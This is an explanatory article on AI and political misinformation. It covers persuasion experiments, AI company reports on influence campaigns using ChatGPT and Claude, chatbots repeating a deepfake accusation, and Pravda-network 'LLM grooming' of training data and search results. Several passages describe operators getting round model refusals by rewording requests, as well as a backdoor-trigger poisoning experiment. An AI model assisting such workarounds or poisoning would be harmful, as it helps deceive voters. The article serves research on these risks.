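Researchers disagree about whether to call such stories misinformation. According to an article from the Pulitzer Center, the APA's consensus statement treats the *Tribune* story as a prime example, while Brendan Nyhan, one of Budak's co-authors, doesn't find that label useful. The disagreement over how common misinformation is stems partly from this choice. A study that counts only disreputable websites would leave out the *Tribune*, while under a broad definition, that one story could outweigh everything the fact-checkers flagged.

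The Facebook method would also work for language models. Researchers could test a sample of a model's claims on people, have raters judge what each claim implies, and weight the results by how many users read claims of that kind. AI companies would have to supply the number of readers, since only they can see what their chatbots write and to how many people.

### Warning people about persuasion

A warning could make people harder to persuade without anyone having to identify the false claims first. That would be especially useful against claims that are true but misleading, because trained labellers struggle to agree on which claims those are.

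*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a language model, some participants read a few sentences explaining that these models can sound confident while being wrong, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. GPT-4.1 then argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second. The models argued against the participant's view, or for a random side if the participant was near the middle.

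The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 37 to 60 percent. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this worked no better than the general warning.

The 48 percent figure depends partly on the averaging method. On a 100-point scale, the combined reduction was 2.1 points, while people who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, which would make the reduction only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The warning clearly helped, but the size of its effect is less certain than the interval around 48 percent suggests. Some participants may also have reported less change because they learned from the warning what the researchers were studying.

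General trust in AI fell by less than 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning made people wary of persuasion in particular. They didn't test whether it also made people resist accurate arguments. If people had discounted GPT-4 Turbo's rebuttals of conspiracy theories by the same proportion, the warning would have removed about half of the benefit.

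A propagandist's chatbot wouldn't display such a warning, so a platform, a school or a public information campaign would have to warn people first. The experiments also covered political attitudes rather than beliefs about facts, and participants gave their final answers soon after reading the warning. People can discount a chatbot's arguments during a conversation because they know the source, but someone who finds the flu claim familiar a month later may no longer remember where they read it.

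## Use of language models in real influence campaigns

In the persuasion experiments, people talked with a model for several minutes. The influence campaigns that AI companies have exposed mostly used models for the simpler task of writing comments, articles and translations, which the operators published under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an unusual case in which an operator copied a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts in Iran. Much of what the models wrote was slanted rather than false, and most of it reached few people.

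### What the models wrote

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign probably run by a social media team at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. Posing as ordinary Americans, the operators used ChatGPT to write short comments and make images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these on X beside links to real news stories about power prices. A fact-checker checking each comment separately might have found little that was false, because the main deception was about who was speaking. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement. OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it needs data centres, though it calls the debate legitimate.

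A related set of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts.

Anthropic exposed a larger operation run by LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, which it published on about 70 websites posing as local newsrooms. Some articles were fabricated, and others were real news reports that Claude had rewritten with a political slant. The agency sometimes ordered opposite versions of one story for different audiences. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the articles contained false claims. It banned the account before the sites had built a real readership, and most of the articles it found had drawn little visible engagement.

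LKM supported whichever side was paying, and readers of one version had no particular reason to come across the other. This made misrepresentation harder to uncover than Gretz and colleagues had hoped it would be with a system able to argue both sides.

The clearest fabrications come from a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. Its operators used Claude to help produce dossiers with made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. They also ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site. Anthropic found no evidence that real communities had picked up the material. The operators' own records showed millions of views for one official's account, but the platform existed partly to inflate such numbers, so they are weak evidence of how many people saw anything.

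In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had a real audience from the start. He gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and it turned them into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded. The station broadcast the material daily, but Anthropic gives no listening figures. Most of the material recycled familiar Russian positions, though the operator also forged government documents.

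### Why most of it reached few people

One batch of tweets written by ChatGPT shows how much a tweet's reach depends on the account that posts it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

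OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. The batch of tweets is stronger evidence that follower counts mattered than that AI authorship mattered less, because it contained no human-written tweets for comparison. Still, it fits Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that reaching people is the hard part of propaganda. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, but even there, one Telegram post that exactly matched Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

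Large volumes of posts can also go almost unnoticed. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote in a status report that his unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or under 0.3 percent, had received over 300 shares or comments. N in the formula for added harm was tiny for nearly all of these posts.

Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads between platforms and communities, not how many people it reaches. Another Russian operation in OpenAI's February report got a low 4 because African news sites had published its articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who appears not to exist. The operation's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. Rybar got a 3, although its main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. Neither rating shows whether readers changed their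 minds.

### What developers don't see

A developer can see only how people use its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages. The Chinese user's reports described experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, open models that anyone can run on their own computers, where no company can monitor the requests.

The published cases aren't a random sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which would make the average campaign look more inventive than it is. Some investigations began with tips from outsiders who had already noticed a campaign, and better-hidden campaigns may have gone undetected.

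Low reach is also partly a result of detection. If a company bans an operator whose fake newsrooms are still new, it never learns how many readers they would have attracted. A campaign that ran undetected for two years could have reached many more people, or it could still have reached almost nobody.

Routine misuse may also be more common than the most striking cases in threat reports suggest. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites reports by Google and OpenAI to argue that hostile groups regularly use AI for basic tasks such as translation and writing phishing messages, and that these uses may do more damage than propaganda.

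### A propaganda site before and after AI

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian-backed network. An independent study, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*), compared what the site published before and after its operators adopted generative AI. This is stronger evidence than most threat reports provide, because the site's earlier articles serve as a baseline.

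The team examined nearly 23,000 articles. They found that the site published roughly twice as much after the change, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. They also found that it covered a wider range of subjects.

*Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey experiment in which people read the campaign's articles from either before or after it began using AI. The later articles were no less credible or persuasive, so AI seems to have given the operators more articles of about the same quality.

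The timing makes AI a likely cause of the increase, but the operators may also have had more money or staff in the later period. Researchers gave the survey participants the articles to read, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people the site reached. If the site's readership stayed the same, a second article on the same day might have added very little.

### The 2026 midterms

Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence campaigns were all active before the US elections of 3 November 2026. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites a person familiar with US intelligence, who said that Russian operators tried to discredit lawmakers who supported Ukraine, Chinese operators targeted races that mattered for US policy on China, and Iranian operators tried to undermine trust in the electoral system.

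That October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operators had used AI to polish articles and pitches to editors, and that a dozen online news outlets had published the articles. Most of the material was about the war in Iran, and only some was about American politics. The Russian efforts included invented claims about Democratic candidates and AI-manipulated videos of celebrities, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

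The best-documented case began on 20 October, a day after early voting opened in Texas. A video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers attributed it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar accusation against Minnesota governor Tim Walz in the previous election.

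The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter, so its claim was unsupported as well as false. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, argues that the chatbots gave the accusation authority by presenting it as an answer.

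Brandt also thinks they could spread it to a much broader audience than any social media post. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked about Talarico that morning. The figure of 850,000 views is firmer, but it doesn't show how many viewers were Texans or how many believed the video.

### Does the Pravda network target chatbots?

Brandt says it isn't clear whether Storm-1516 meant to reach chatbots or merely benefited from them. Researchers have disagreed on the same question about the Pravda network, which copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and spreads it across nearly 300 sites. NewsGuard counted 6.3 million articles that the network published in 2025 repeating 115 false claims (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*), or about 55,000 articles per claim.

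The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the Pravda network seemed intended to influence chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this "LLM grooming". NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* quotes John Mark Dougan, an American-born propagandist working in Russia, telling a Moscow conference in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was at least circulating in Russia, but it is indirect evidence of Pravda's aims because he belongs to Storm-1516, not Pravda.

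The network could influence chatbots through their training text or through the pages they find when they search the web. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research lab DFRLab, looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

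Each release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if one release held all 40,000, they would make up only 1 in 50,000. That share is negligible for most subjects, but if hardly anyone else has written about a claim, a few dozen copies could be most of what a model learns about it.

DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from Pravda because the open Meta model it used had a training cut-off of December 2023, before most of the articles existed. When given the first sentence of an older article by the Russian broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It could not do the same for another Russian propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. A model therefore doesn't necessarily learn the pages in the archive, and one that can recite an article won't necessarily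 endorse it when someone asks whether it is true.

DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of different sizes produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. Nothing else in the training text contradicted those documents, whereas a false claim about Ukraine is usually contradicted by accurate reporting.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tests the other route, web search, and doubts the grooming explanation. The table shows how often the chatbots in that study cited Pravda sites:

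| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 prompts) | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts from NewsGuard's report (5) | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims matching Pravda stories (5) | 160 | 20 |

Only 4 of those 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. About ten others presented the network's sites as one side of a set of conflicting reports, which still makes the sites seem more credible than they are.

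The researchers reason that successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of prompts. But a search tool that finds good sources will tend to use them whether or not somebody is trying to manipulate it. The citation counts are good evidence that Pravda is cited mainly where reliable coverage is missing. They are weak evidence of its operators' intentions, and they don't capture influence that came through training without producing a citation.

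The two explanations are compatible. Someone can invent a detail that no reliable outlet has covered and then be the first to publish on it. For example, a Russian operation that impersonates credible organisations claimed that, according to Human Rights Watch, 450 Ukrainians die each month trying to cross the Tisza river to avoid military service. Eleven Pravda sites spread the claim. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths on all the country's borders in four years. When Marchl and colleagues asked Claude a leading question about the figure in April 2026, it confirmed the claim and cited a Pravda site.

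Later evidence gives somewhat more support to the idea that the targeting is deliberate. Drozdiak reports that CASM Technology, a British research company, found Russian actors favoring chatbots over ordinary search as a target. In nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group as legitimate. That share, like the audit rates, depends on which questions were asked.

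A developer can block known propaganda sites from a chatbot's searches, but the material may still reach the chatbot through other sites. Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK, according to The Decoder. News reports about Pravda may also push its sites up in search results, Marc Faddoul of the nonprofit AI Forensics told NewsGuard. A chatbot that finds only one obscure source for a claim should tell the user so.

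### Whether truthful models limit misuse

A model that answers honest questions correctly can still write falsehoods for someone who asks for them. Claude repeated the fewest falsehoods in all seven NewsGuard audits published between March 2025 and February 2026, yet LKM, the Malaysian platform and several people working for Russian state media all used it. Most of the newer models in the conspiracy experiments also argued for a theory when told to.

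In the Malaysian case, Claude researched the allegations in the dossiers and found nothing to corroborate them. It also identified one document as material for political defamation and refused to help with it. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building. Claude had identified the problem, but whether it helped depended on how the operator described the task.

Refusals removed the worst requests without stopping the campaigns. In the Central African Republic, Claude wouldn't name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Later that month, he asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without it. (The videos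 OpenAI found had single-digit views.)

Operators often supply the claims themselves and ask the model only to rewrite or translate them, so the model needs no knowledge of the subject. Accurate text can even be useful to a deceiver. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted a supposed think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to experts on the think tank's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, much of it genuine research. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the site. A more truthful model would not have prevented this, and might have made the posts more convincing.

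Truthfulness limits misuse when a campaign relies on chatbots to spread its claims. If Gemini and Copilot had told people that nobody had confirmed the accusation against Talarico, Storm-1516 would have had one fewer way to spread it. Truthful answers protect people who ask in good faith from propaganda, but they don't stop propagandists from using the same model to write it.

### What developers' policies cover

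OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their products to deceive people about elections, and ban accounts that they connect to covert influence campaigns. Such rules are hard to build into a model because the text alone often doesn't show that someone is breaking them. For example, an American homeowner is allowed to ask ChatGPT for an angry comment about data centres and electricity bills, but a covert operator posing as that homeowner is not, even if the requests are identical. The companies therefore depend on investigators who look at patterns across an account, such as where its user seems to be and where the text ends up.

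OpenAI also used to assess persuasion as a risk before releasing a model. In December 2023, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. That version rated each model's persuasiveness from low to critical, and OpenAI said it would not release a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, arguing that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI said it would address the rest through its rules on political manipulation and its investigations of misuse.

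The change can be defended on the grounds that the skill that would have raised a model's rating also let GPT-4 Turbo talk people out of conspiracy theories, and that most of the exposed campaigns failed because they lacked an audience rather than because their text was unpersuasive. But bans come only after an operator has started work, and investigators can miss some operators. A test before release would also show whether a model was unusually persuasive in conversation, which matters more as people spend more time talking to chatbots.

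By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its safety framework tracks in September 2025. It set the threshold at models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale. A campaign like LKM's, which published thousands of articles that hardly anyone read, would fall far below that threshold.
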